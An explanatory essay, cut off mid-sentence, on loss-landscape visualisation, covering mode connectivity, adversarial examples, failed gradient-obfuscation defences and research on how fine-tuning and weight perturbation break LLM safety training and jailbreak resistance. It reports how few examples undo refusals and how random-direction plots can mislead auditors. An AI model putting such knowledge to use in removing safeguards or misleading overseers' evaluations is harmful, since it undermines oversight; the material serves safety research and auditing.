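The smooth curve is still common in small networks. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve physical equations, the loss fell steadily along the line in all 60 trials.

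### The curve does not predict test accuracy

In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) tested whether the curve predicts how well the trained model performs on new data. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, changed one part of the training at a time, and averaged most results over ten runs. With standard settings, the loss along the line had a long plateau, then dropped suddenly near the end.

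| Change to the training | Loss along the line | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start from a network pretrained on ImageNet | Falls steadily | Higher |
| Train on fewer images | Falls steadily | Lower |
| Cut weight decay to a fifth | Falls steadily | Lower |
| Raise weight decay | Long plateau | Lower |

A steady fall accompanied better accuracy in one row and worse accuracy in two others. The standard settings and a worse model both showed a plateau.

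Vlaar and Frankle also took runs without weight decay that had a barrier on the line, and trained again from the weights at the barrier's highest point. These weights had a higher loss than random ones, but training from them was faster and reached a higher final test accuracy, and the new line had no barrier. This is evidence against the idea that barriers mark regions where training is difficult.

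Their results also weaken the idea that long distances cause bumps. The loss fell steadily at fixed learning rates of 0.1 and 0.001 but not at 0.01, even though 0.1 should move the weights furthest.

### Why the loss stays high for most of the line

*Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) attributes the plateau to the different rates at which weights and biases affect the output along the line. Suppose the starting weights are close to zero and only the last layer has biases. At a fraction t of the way along the line, every layer's weights are about t times their trained values. The part of the output that depends on the input passes through all r layers, so it is about t^r times its final strength, while the last layer's biases are about t times theirs. Halfway along the line for a ten-layer network, the input-dependent part is at about 0.001 of its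 final strength and the biases are at 0.5. The network then assigns every image to the class with the largest bias, which gives an error of 90 per cent with ten equally common classes.

The biases differ even when all classes are equally common, because the network learns some classes earlier than others. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, a class's bias starts to fall once the network has learned that class, so the last class learned ends up with the largest bias.

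Their experiments mostly agree with this account. Networks without biases had a much shorter error plateau or none. The plateau also shrank when the team kept the biases but mixed those of layer h in proportion to t^h, to match the weights. Neither change affected the loss curve much, because the input-dependent part is tiny for small t either way. Deeper networks and smaller starting weights lengthened both plateaus. Training succeeded in all these settings.

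Wang and colleagues also constructed two functions that separate the shape of the line from the difficulty of the problem. Minimising the first is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, yet from suitable starting points the line to the minimum falls in a smooth, convex curve. The other function has the shape of a circular moat around a hill, with its deepest point in the south:

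f = (1 − sin φ / 3)(r⁴ − 2r²),

where r is the distance from the centre and φ the angle. Small downhill steps from almost any starting point lead into the moat and around it to the minimum. (The proof says "any non-zero" starting point, but from a point exactly due north the steps end at a saddle.) The straight line from a point just beside the moat's northern end crosses the hill, so the function rises from about −0.67 to nearly 0 before it falls to −1.33.

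### Barriers between two trained networks

If a developer trains the same network twice from different random weights, the straight line between the two sets of trained weights usually crosses a region of very high loss. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) show in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* that the trained networks do not sit in isolated valleys, contrary to what they describe as the common inference.

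The 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues already contained a counterexample. Its loss, (ab − 1)², is the same as that of the two-weight network that showed why filters need rescaling. Halfway along the straight line from that network (a = 1, b = 1) to its rescaled copy (a = 10, b = 0.1), the output is about three times too large. But the curve ab = 1 also joins the two, and the loss is zero everywhere on it.

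To look for such curves in real networks, Garipov and colleagues hold the trained weights w₁ and w₂ fixed and add a third list of weights, θ, that bends the path:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂.

A program picks a random t, computes the loss at φ(t), adjusts θ to lower it, and repeats. This table gives the highest test error on each path.

| Network and images | Trained networks | Straight line | Curve |
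|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 80.0% | 6.2% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 29.9% | 99.0% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% |

VGG-16 does no better than guessing on the straight line between two trained networks, but it works as well as those networks along a curve between them that is about one and a half times as long.

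Garipov and colleagues also plotted the loss in a plane through three independently trained copies of ResNet-164, where each copy appeared in its own pit. They then plotted the loss in a plane through two of the same copies and the bend θ, where a corridor of low loss joined the two pits. Both plots are exact slices of the loss surface, but only the second contains the corridor.

In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) reached the same conclusion with a different method. They placed a chain of intermediate networks on the straight line between two trained networks, then moved each one to reduce its loss, but only at right angles to the chain so that it would not slide to either end. For DenseNet-40-12 on CIFAR-10, the highest training loss on the resulting paths averaged 0.0046, compared with 0.0008 at the ends and 2.3 for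 an untrained network. Test error rose from 5.6 to 6.0 per cent. In a small network with one convolutional layer of 12 channels, training loss rose from 0.54 to 0.64. The search may miss a lower path, so these figures are upper limits on the true barriers.

When Garipov's team averaged the predictions of the network at one end of a path with those of a network 40 per cent of the way along it, the error was already as low as when they averaged the predictions of both ends. Networks along the path must therefore make mistakes that differ enough for averaging to help, so the paths do not merely rescale one network into another.

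### Wedges that cross

*Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (Fort and Jastrzebski, 2019) proposes a simple geometric model of these findings. In this model, a wedge is a region of D-dimensional space that extends indefinitely along n axes and is thin along the rest. There is a wedge for every choice of n axes, with n only slightly smaller than D, and the loss at any point is its distance to the nearest wedge.

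With D = 3 and n = 2, the wedges are three planes that cross at right angles, like a floor and two walls extended in all directions. If one network is at (4, 4, 0), on the floor, and another is at (0, 4, 4), on a wall, the midpoint of the line between them is (2, 4, 2). That point is 2 away from the nearest plane, so its loss is 2. But a path that turns at (0, 4, 0), where the floor meets the wall, has zero loss throughout.

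The paths that Fort and Jastrzebski found between small image classifiers deviated from the straight line in roughly one direction along the first half and in a nearly perpendicular direction along the second half, as they would if they changed wedges in the middle.

The model also predicts low-loss surfaces that join several networks. This is a stronger claim than that paths join each pair, because the paths between three networks could form a ring around a region of high loss. Fort and Jastrzebski looked for surfaces of m dimensions joining m + 1 networks and found them for m up to 10. They had designed the model to reproduce earlier results, so confirming this new prediction is better evidence for the model than its agreement with those results.

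The wedges could also explain the round bowls seen in random planes. From a point near a wedge, the loss rises at almost the same rate in nearly every random direction. The point therefore appears to lie at the bottom of a round bowl, even though the wedge extends indefinitely along most of the axes.

### Swapping two neurons

Some barriers arise because neurons have no fixed order. If a developer swaps two neurons in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order, so the network computes the same function. This is called permutation symmetry. A layer of 100 neurons has about 10^158 possible orders.

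Take a network with two ReLU neurons, A and B, and the output

v_A · max(0, w_A x) + v_B · max(0, w_B x).

With w_A = 1, w_B = −1 and both v equal to 1, the network computes the absolute value of x, because A responds to positive inputs and B to negative ones. The relabelled copy, with w_A = −1 and w_B = 1, computes the same function. Halfway between them, w_A and w_B are both zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. If the training examples are x = 1 and x = −1, each with target output 1, the average squared error along the line rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0.

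This barrier is real because w_A must pass through zero on any path between the two networks. At that point only B can respond, and B cannot respond to both positive and negative inputs, so the average error is at least 0.5.

Now add a neuron C with w_C = −1 and v_C = 0. It contributes nothing to the output, and the straight line gives exactly the same loss curve as before. But a path with zero loss now exists, by a manoeuvre that Draxler and colleagues describe for a similar network:

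1. C takes over from B: v_C rises from 0 to 1 while v_B falls from 1 to 0.
2. B, which no longer affects the output, moves w_B from −1 to 1 and then takes over from A in the same way.
3. A moves w_A from 1 to −1 and takes over from C.

The two line plots are identical, but only one pair of networks is separated by a loss barrier on every path. The other pair is connected because its networks have a spare neuron, which fits Draxler's finding that barriers shrink as networks get wider and deeper.

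### Matching neurons before drawing the line

A program can search for the order of one network's neurons that best matches the other's. *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) describes matching neurons by either their weights or their activations. In the two-neuron example, the program would swap A and B back, and the barrier would disappear.

*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) recounts a 2022 conjecture that most pairs of trained networks have no loss barrier on the straight line between them once the neurons of one are suitably reordered. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) supports this with examples of networks that a straight line connects after reordering, but it also reports failures and much greater difficulty with narrow networks. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves a result for networks without non-linear activation functions. If the weights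 are invertible and each hidden layer has at least two neurons, a zero-loss path joins any two perfect solutions after a suitable reordering, though the path need not be straight.

Even after matching, the mixture may have weak activations. If two neurons have uncorrelated activations of equal variance, their average has only half that variance. *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* calls this variance collapse and describes a repair that rescales and shifts the activations to match the average statistics of the original networks. A high loss on the line can therefore be partly due to weak activations.

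Very wide networks may not need matching. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* cites 2026 work in which the barriers on lines between networks tended to disappear as the networks got wider, even without reordering. The proposed reason is that each network's weights do not respond to most of the directions the other uses, so the mixture acts like both networks running side by side.

Connecting trained networks in pairs does not prove that they all share one valley. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak property, in which each pair may have its own reordering of neurons, from a strong one, in which each network gets a single order that works with all the others. Pairwise plots can establish the weak property without establishing the strong one. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes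 one of the existing methods that look for orders suited to several networks at once.

### Claims that a straight line can settle

If the loss stays low along the whole line between two trained networks, the line itself is a low-loss path joining them. The only uncertainty is whether the loss rises between the points where it was computed. The plot also shows whether a developer can average the two sets of weights. Averaging often works for models with a common origin. Vlaar and Frankle cite an experiment in which two copies of ResNet-50 trained from the same pretrained weights had no loss barrier between them, while copies trained from scratch did.

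A barrier shows only that the mixtures on the line are bad. Suppose a company trains a model to stop giving dangerous instructions, plots the line back to the old weights, and presents a high barrier as evidence that users cannot undo the change. Retraining can take a different path, and the VGG-16 networks above have 90 per cent error on the line but 7 per cent on a nearby curve. An auditor should ask the company to try retraining the model to give dangerous instructions again.

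A smooth line can mislead in the opposite direction, because it shows that a downhill route exists but not that training took it or could easily have found it. If a developer offers such a plot as evidence that training went smoothly, the auditor should ask for the weights saved during training and examine those instead.

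## Directions that random sampling misses: adversarial examples and language-model weights

Unlike a straight line between two networks, a random direction isn't chosen for a reason, so it is likely to miss the steep directions when a function is nearly flat in almost every direction and very steep in a few. Researchers first ran into this problem in input space, where changes too small to see can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. It also affects newer claims about language models, whose safety training seems to survive random changes to the weights but often does not survive further training.

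### How small changes add up

Suppose a function multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight of +1 or −1 and adds up the results. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, n is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. Every input then changes by the same small amount ε, either up or down.

If each change has the same sign as its weight, every term in the sum rises by ε and the output rises by 150,528ε. If a coin toss decides each sign, about half the terms rise and the other half fall, so most of the changes cancel. The variances of independent changes add, so the output typically shifts by √150,528·ε, or about 388ε.

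Suppose the inputs run from 0 to 1 and ε is 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. Random signs then shift the output by about 1.5, and the worst signs shift it by about 590. Both altered images are a distance of ε√n from the original, and both look the same as the original to a person.

Trying more random signs would not help. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random terms, shows that random signs have less than a 1 in 10^326 chance of reaching even a tenth of the largest shift.

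Near an input, a smooth function is approximately linear, with the gradient as its weights. A short step of fixed length changes the output in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient. For a random direction in n dimensions, this cosine is typically about 1/√n in size, so the function is about √n times flatter in that direction than along its gradient. The difference is even greater for curvature. If the Hessian has only one nonzero eigenvalue, κ, the curvature along a random direction is κ/n on average.

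### Adversarial examples and random noise

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues searched small balls around photographs that a classifier recognised, and found images that look unchanged but get the wrong label. Many researchers had assumed that a classifier would recognise everything in such a ball. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave much like the linear function above.

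Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how much larger random noise must be than a worst-case change to alter a classifier's answer. Let r be the distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary. If the boundary is flat, a straight path at an angle φ to the shortest route reaches it after a distance of r/cos φ. For a random direction in d dimensions, cos φ is about 1/√d, so random noise needs a length of about √d·r. The nearest error within a random m-dimensional subspace is about √(d/m)·r away.

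Fawzi and colleagues prove that these estimates also hold for curved boundaries if the curvature times r stays below about 0.2·m/d, which is a strict condition when m is small. Their plots suggest that real classifiers meet it when m is a thousandth of d, but it remains unclear whether the estimates hold for single random directions.

They tested the formula on four image classifiers, using 1,000 images for each and subspaces that ranged from the whole input space down to a hundredth of its dimensions. On average, the measured distances were 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted ones. A search confined to a hundredth of the dimensions therefore finds errors at only about ten times the shortest distance, and a change of that size can still be hard to see. In one demonstration, a network labelled an image "pineapple" after they added copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" that were too faint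 to see. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) extended the √d rule for linear classifiers to other kinds of random noise and confirmed the predictions on deep image networks.

A random plane is a subspace with m = 2. For an image with 150,528 inputs, the nearest error in such a plane is typically about 270 times as far away as the nearest error overall. If the model has a single flat boundary and an auditor plots a random plane out to 100 times the distance to the nearest error overall, the chance that the plot contains any error is about 1 in 1,900.

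### Broad regions, not isolated pockets

Adversarial examples seem to fill dense regions of the input space rather than tiny, isolated pockets, even though random noise hardly ever produces them. A slice can test this if one of its axes points towards an error. Fawzi and colleagues drew the class regions in planes that contained the shortest route to an error and one random direction. The boundary was almost straight, except where the boundaries with two different classes met, and everything on its far side had the wrong label. Warde-Farley and Goodfellow used similar cross-sections to argue against isolated pockets, and Fawzi and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which Tabacof and Valle found the dense regions.

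Errors can be common even when small random steps from a correctly handled input rarely find them. If a flat boundary separates correct outputs from errors, half of the space lies on the error side. But in high dimensions, almost every short step from a point near the boundary runs nearly parallel to it, so random steps can fail to cross it.

### Flat loss plots and defences that failed

A developer who has trained a classifier to resist adversarial examples may show a plot of the loss around an image, but a smooth, flat surface doesn't prove that the classifier is robust. If the plot's axes are random directions, the surface would look flat for an undefended classifier too. Even with better axes, it can be flat just because the classifier is very confident.

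In a classifier with two classes, the margin M is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. The usual loss is log(1 + e^(−M)), and the answer becomes wrong when M drops below zero. At an image with a margin of 1, the loss is 0.31. If the developer multiplies all scores by 100, the margin becomes 100 and the loss about 4 × 10^(−44). Halfway to the boundary, where the margin is 50, the loss is still only about 2 × 10^(−22). The plot is now flat almost all the way to the boundary, but every image still gets the same label and the nearest error is exactly as close. The scaling does defeat a search that follows the slope of the loss, because the slope is now nearly zero.

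Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were meant to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which are gradients that are missing, incorrect, random or too extreme to be useful. Stronger attacks could get around this protection.

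Other researchers began using a list of five warning signs to decide whether a defence had this weakness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the signs do not cover every case, so a defence that shows none of them may still be weak.

A slice also helped explain why one defence had looked better than it was. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes a training method that pushes a network to give similar scores to an image and its adversarial copy, and calls the method the "best-yet defense" against a standard attack. Engstrom and colleagues found in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) that the method was not robust to the attacks it was meant to withstand. They also plotted the loss around an image along two directions, one given by the signs of the gradient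 and the other by random signs. The surface was bumpier than an ordinary network's, and the loss sometimes fell near the image. On such a surface, a search that moves uphill can get stuck before it reaches an error, so a failed search is weak evidence that the network is safe.

*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) reports the same problem with two related methods, which made the surface harder to search without making the network more robust. It also finds that adversarial logit pairing is not much better than adversarial training alone, in which the network learns from altered images. The bumpy plots help explain the original result, but a more thorough search was needed to show that the defence failed.

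Image classifiers have become more robust since then, but the problem remains. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 defended models from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every model with the same four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6 per cent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5 per cent for the best undefended model. When the attacks may change each colour value by up to 8/255, the robust model's accuracy falls to 75.28 per cent, so the attacks defeat it on about one in five of the images it would otherwise recognise. Stronger attacks could lower the figure further. On ImageNet, where the limit is 4/255, the 30 defended models average 73.1 per cent without an attack and 46.7 per cent under attack. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024.

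### The safety basin

In a model with seven billion weights, √n is about 84,000. The difference between random and worst-case directions could therefore be far larger in a language model's weight space than in an image classifier's input space.

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) undoes the safety training of language models. They found that on the straight line from LLaMA2-7B to its safety-trained version, LLaMA2-7B-chat, safety stayed constant near the safety-trained end. They then checked whether other directions and other models had the same flat region. For each of four open models (LLaMA2-7B-chat, Vicuna-7B-v1.5 and the instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B), they drew a random direction in weight space and scaled each layer's part of it to the length of that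 layer's weights. At 20 points along this direction, they gave the altered model 80 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of requests the model did not refuse.

In all four models, the rate stayed close to its original value near the trained weights and jumped sharply farther away. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a safety basin. The basin also appeared with a different set of requests, and when another language model judged the answers. It was wider for LLaMA2-13B-chat than for LLaMA2-7B-chat.

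The main measurements count an answer as unsafe if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. This works while the model writes normally. At a step of −0.25, LLaMA2-7B-chat gave fluent instructions for spreading computer viruses, and at +0.25 it refused. At steps of −0.5 and +0.5 it produced gibberish, which the test counts as unsafe because it contains no refusal phrase. Answers counted as unsafe at the outer edge of the plot may therefore be gibberish rather than harmful instructions.

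To summarise a basin in one number, Peng and colleagues propose a score called VISAGE. With the attack success rate S in per cent, it is the average of

100 − S(α)

over steps α between −0.5 and 0.5 at which S is below 100. They average it over three random directions. LLaMA2-7B-chat scores 85.3, while Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scores 77.4 in one of their tables and 73.3 in another. Because the average leaves out points where every attack succeeds, the score measures the depth of the basin and not its width. A model that refuses everything inside its basin scores 100 whether the basin ends at a step of 0.05 or 0.4. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and leave a measure of width to later work.

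They also present VISAGE as a way to measure the risk of fine-tuning in advance. To test it, they fine-tuned two of the models on harmful examples and measured the attack success rate on all 520 AdvBench requests.

| Model | VISAGE | Before fine-tuning | After 10 harmful examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.3 or 77.4 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

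The model with the higher score was slightly safer each time, but with only two models, a random guess would get the order right half the time. For an auditor, the difference of one to four percentage points matters less than the fact that ten examples were enough to break both models.

Peng and colleagues point out that random directions miss the path of fine-tuning because they are nearly perpendicular to it. To show this path, they plotted the weights saved during fine-tuning on a plane computed from the original and fine-tuned weights. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples moved the model out of the basin. When they added 100 safe examples, the model stayed inside, and the attack success rate remained below 2 per cent. They conclude that a model stays safe as long as fine-tuning keeps it within the basin.

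If the basin means all the weights at which the model is safe, this conclusion is true by definition. It is useful only if an overseer can measure the basin beforehand, for instance by finding the distance at which random changes to the weights start to do harm.

Random changes to the weights also affected jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Of six prompts known to work on LLaMA2-7B-chat, four succeeded against the original weights, but the prompts succeeded much less often against some slightly altered copies of the model. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could get around a defence based on such changes by looking for prompts that work on many altered copies at once.

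### Most directions and the worst direction

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) plotted random and worst-case directions side by side in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. Their "most-case landscape" follows a random direction, and their "worst-case landscape" follows a direction of the same length chosen by a search for damaging directions. They tested general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B-2410, and scored each answer as right or wrong.

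All four abilities had a basin along random directions. Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score stayed at 0.84 until the random changes exceeded about 0.0015 per weight. Larger models had wider basins, and Qwen2.5-32B's was almost twice as wide as the 7B version's. But along the worst-case direction, every score collapsed at the first step in the plot. The plot shows no smaller steps, so the true distance to failure could be much shorter.

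To address the objection that a few random directions might not represent the rest, Chen and colleagues drew 100,000 samples. They concluded, with 99 per cent confidence, that more than 90 per cent of directions left Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged at the noise level they tested. This is good evidence about most directions, but some could still be disastrous, and someone who fine-tunes a model does not pick a direction at random.

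The basin's flat floor is partly a result of right-or-wrong scoring. When Chen and colleagues instead measured the probability that the model gives to the correct text, the curve was smooth, with no flat floor. They think this explains why Peng's team saw capabilities decline gradually. But they argue that the scoring doesn't fully explain the basin, because under random noise Qwen2.5-7B worded its refusal of a hacking request in several ways and still refused every time.

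To compare the basin with real fine-tuning, they estimated its radius. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 in each of seven billion weights has a total length of 0.003 × √(7 × 10^9), or about 251. They then measured how far apart pairs of models are in weight space.

| Starting model | Compared with | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned on the harmful AdvBench data | 0.071 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned on Alpaca, ordinary instructions, with a small learning rate | 0.25 |
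| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned on Alpaca with a larger learning rate | 3.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Its base version | 25.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Its official long-context version | 152.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | A model distilled from DeepSeek | 358.99 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that common kinds of fine-tuning stay within the basin, although the last distance in the table is larger than the radius of 251. The shortest distance, from fine-tuning on harmful data, is more troubling. It was less than a three-thousandth of the radius, yet along the direction of such fine-tuning safety collapsed quickly while the other abilities survived. The radius is uncertain because the paper uses several noise levels for the basin, from 0.001 to 0.03. But even the lowest level gives a radius of about 84, more than a thousand times the distance moved.

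The basin was narrower along the direction of ordinary Alpaca training than along a random direction, while the basin towards the official long-context version was much like a random direction's. Chen and colleagues also examined a dataset of deliberately insecure code. Other researchers had found that training a model on this dataset made it misbehave on unrelated questions. The basin for safety was much narrower along the direction of training on insecure code than along the direction of training on secure code, but the basins for general knowledge were about equally wide.

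They also derive a guarantee that covers every direction, including the worst. Let p be the model's average score when random noise of size σ disturbs its weights, and let D be the distance that fine-tuning moves them. The average score with noise after fine-tuning is then at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, this lower limit is 0.5 at a distance of about 0.004 and only 0.02 at a distance of 0.01. All the distances in the table are longer than that. The guarantee also applies only to a model whose owner adds random noise to the weights, not to the original model. It shows how little a wide random basin can promise about the worst direction. Noise of size σ in every weight has a length of σ√n, but the guarantee runs out after a few multiples of σ.

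They also argue that random noise sets an upper limit on the harm from benign fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is meant to improve a model and noise is not. Their measurements on a 127-million-weight version of GPT-2 contradict this for noise and fine-tuning changes of the same length. Random noise of 0.03 per weight raised the model's loss on the kind of text it was first trained on from 3.05 to 6.08. Fine-tuning on C4, a collection of web pages, raised it to 6.26, even though the root-mean-square change was 200 times smaller, at 0.00015 per weight.

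Resistance to random weight noise may still help to rank models by how well they withstand fine-tuning, even though it greatly underestimates the harm from fine-tuning. In the experiment, a version of the model that had learned under such noise withstood further noise better than versions trained in five other ways, and it also forgot less when fine-tuning moved the weights far.

### What later papers made of the basin

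Several later papers adopted the safety basin together with its random directions. *AsFT* (2025) includes random directions in its formal definition of a basin. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) cites a VISAGE score of 56.1, well above those of the methods it was compared with, as evidence of robustness to "parameter noise and adaptation". The score is reasonable evidence of robustness to noise, but a test in random directions does not measure robustness to adaptation, which means fine-tuning. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), however, reports that models with higher scores need more harmful data before their safety breaks. An overseer would want to see this link tested on many models.

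Some of the confusion comes from how "sharp" and "wide" are defined. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) defines sharpness as the curvature in the steepest direction, but calls a basin wide if the loss rises slowly in most directions. By these definitions, a model can both be very sharp and lie in a wide basin.

Other researchers have started to measure the directions that matter. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) calculates how much a model's safety changes per unit of movement along a chosen direction, including during fine-tuning. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) describes new coordinates for the weights that concentrate safety in a few directions, so that fine-tuning can avoid changing them. The pattern also appears in activations. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found that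 changing a model's activations along the steepest directions reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions tested.

### How harmless training reaches the steep directions

Training on harmful examples obviously pushes a model towards harmful answers. It is less clear why training on mathematics problems or ordinary instructions would move its weights in the few directions that damage safety.

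Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, first prove that it would not if fine-tuning moved the weights at random. They describe a model's sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly small weight changes alter the model's output probabilities. A random step of length η reduces the model's performance on a safety skill by about

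(η²/2n) · tr F

on average. With billions of weights in the denominator, the harm is tiny unless the trace is enormous. The same reasoning would suggest that fine-tuning on an unrelated task is safe, because its direction should be nearly perpendicular to the sensitive ones.

Springer and colleagues argue that this may be true of the first step but need not remain true. A model with two weights shows how. Let x be a weight that the new task uses and y a weight on which safety depends, and let the fine-tuning loss be

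L = −x + cxy.

Both weights start at zero. The direction of steepest descent is then exactly along x, so checking the first step reveals no threat to safety. But the slope along y is cx, which grows as x grows. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about −ct²/2. If the harm to safety is ½λy², it is about λc²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the harm by 16.

Their general theorem gives the same fourth-power growth. It requires that a few sharp directions govern the skill, that fine-tuning starts out nearly perpendicular to them, and that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them. They call the resulting damage inevitable, but that is true only under these conditions, and the theorem covers only early training. It could explain why safety sometimes seems to fail suddenly after changing little at first.

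The experiments test parts of the theory, but not the fourth-power law itself. In Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, a few directions did dominate the estimated Fisher matrix. Springer and colleagues calculated how strongly the weight changes from seven fine-tuning datasets overlapped with the sensitive directions. When fine-tuning could change all the weights, the overlap mostly separated the datasets that damaged safety from the less harmful ones. One set of ordinary instructions, selected for its similarity to harmful data, was an exception. The overlap did not give clear predictions for LoRA, a popular method that restricts weight changes to a few dimensions.

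Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found, in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, that a few directions dominate safety. The steepest direction in each block of weights accounted for 49 per cent of the sum of the block's 64 largest Fisher eigenvalues for safety, compared with 27 per cent for science questions. But safety training had made the model much flatter, reducing the largest eigenvalue by a factor of about 100 through most of the network. Even a plot along the steepest direction would therefore have looked reassuring.

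Just 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate from near zero to as much as 85.7 per cent. Examples chosen at random did about as much damage as those whose gradients conflicted most with safety. In the last layer, one measure of steepness rose 11.2-fold for safety but only 1.2-fold for science questions, on which accuracy fell by about 10 per cent. The model could still recognise harmful requests and still had an internal signal for refusal, but a stronger signal for compliance overrode it. A few safety examples could restore the refusals.

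The misleading flatness may have the same cause as in the two-class classifier with its scores multiplied by 100. Guo and colleagues estimate the Fisher matrix from the gradients of refusals, which are close to zero when a model is already almost certain to refuse. They found the model's fragility only by fine-tuning it and testing it again.

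## Principal component plots of training and of noise

Plots along random directions miss rare steep directions, and a worst-case search needs a particular harm to look for. Principal component analysis (PCA) instead computes the plot's axes from the data, choosing the directions in which the points vary most. Researchers use it to plot activations and the path a network takes through weight space during training. Each plot comes with a number, the explained variance, that seems to measure how much of the data the plot shows. But this number can be very high for pure noise, and a plot with high explained variance can leave out what the network learned.

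### How PCA chooses the axes

PCA starts from a matrix X with one row for each of m points and one column for each dimension.

1. Subtract the mean of each column, which gives the centred matrix X̂.
2. Compute the covariance matrix X̂ᵀX̂/m, whose entries record how the columns vary together.
3. Find its eigenvectors. The one with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, is the direction of greatest variance and the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones.
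4. Project the centred points onto the first two components and plot them.

The explained variance of component k is its eigenvalue λ_k divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. For example, the four points (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have mean zero. Their squared distances from the centre add up to 16 along the rising diagonal and 4 along the falling one. The first component is therefore the rising diagonal, and its explained variance is 16/20, or 80 per cent.

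The plane of the first two principal components keeps at least as much of the points' variance as any other plane. An online course by SOCR, a statistics resource at the University of Michigan, also derives PCA by minimizing the squared error between the original points and their projections onto the plane, and proves that this gives the same result.

For a network with 25 million weights, the covariance matrix would have more than 600 trillion entries. A program can instead use the m by m matrix X̂X̂ᵀ, which contains the dot products between the centred points and has the same non-zero eigenvalues. These dot products depend only on the distances between the points, so two sets of points with the same distances give the same PCA plot, apart from mirror images.

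### Training paths in two dimensions

Li and colleagues also plotted the path that training takes. In a plane of two random directions, almost none of the movement was visible. They then plotted the path with one axis running from the starting weights to the final weights and one random axis. The path looked straight, but only because the random axis again captured almost none of the movement.

PCA gave much better pictures. Li and colleagues saved the weights of VGG-9 after every epoch (a full pass through the training data), subtracted the final weights from each copy and applied PCA to the differences. Two components accounted for 40 to 90 per cent of the variation. The researchers concluded that the path is "very low dimensional", and considered this compatible with the wide, nearly convex regions in their loss plots.

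They already suspected this because, in the failed plots, the random axis captured orders of magnitude less variation than the axis along the path. But a random axis in n dimensions captures on average 1/n of the variation of any path, however many dimensions the path uses, so the comparison would have been much the same for a path that never repeated a direction.

The PCA plots also combine a slice with a projection. The contours show the loss of networks that lie exactly on the plane, while the dots are projections of saved networks that mostly lie off it. The contour under a dot therefore does not show that saved network's loss, and the error can be large if the plane captures only 40 per cent of the variation.

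### A random walk gives the same picture

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, asked what the same method shows when there is nothing to find. In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step,

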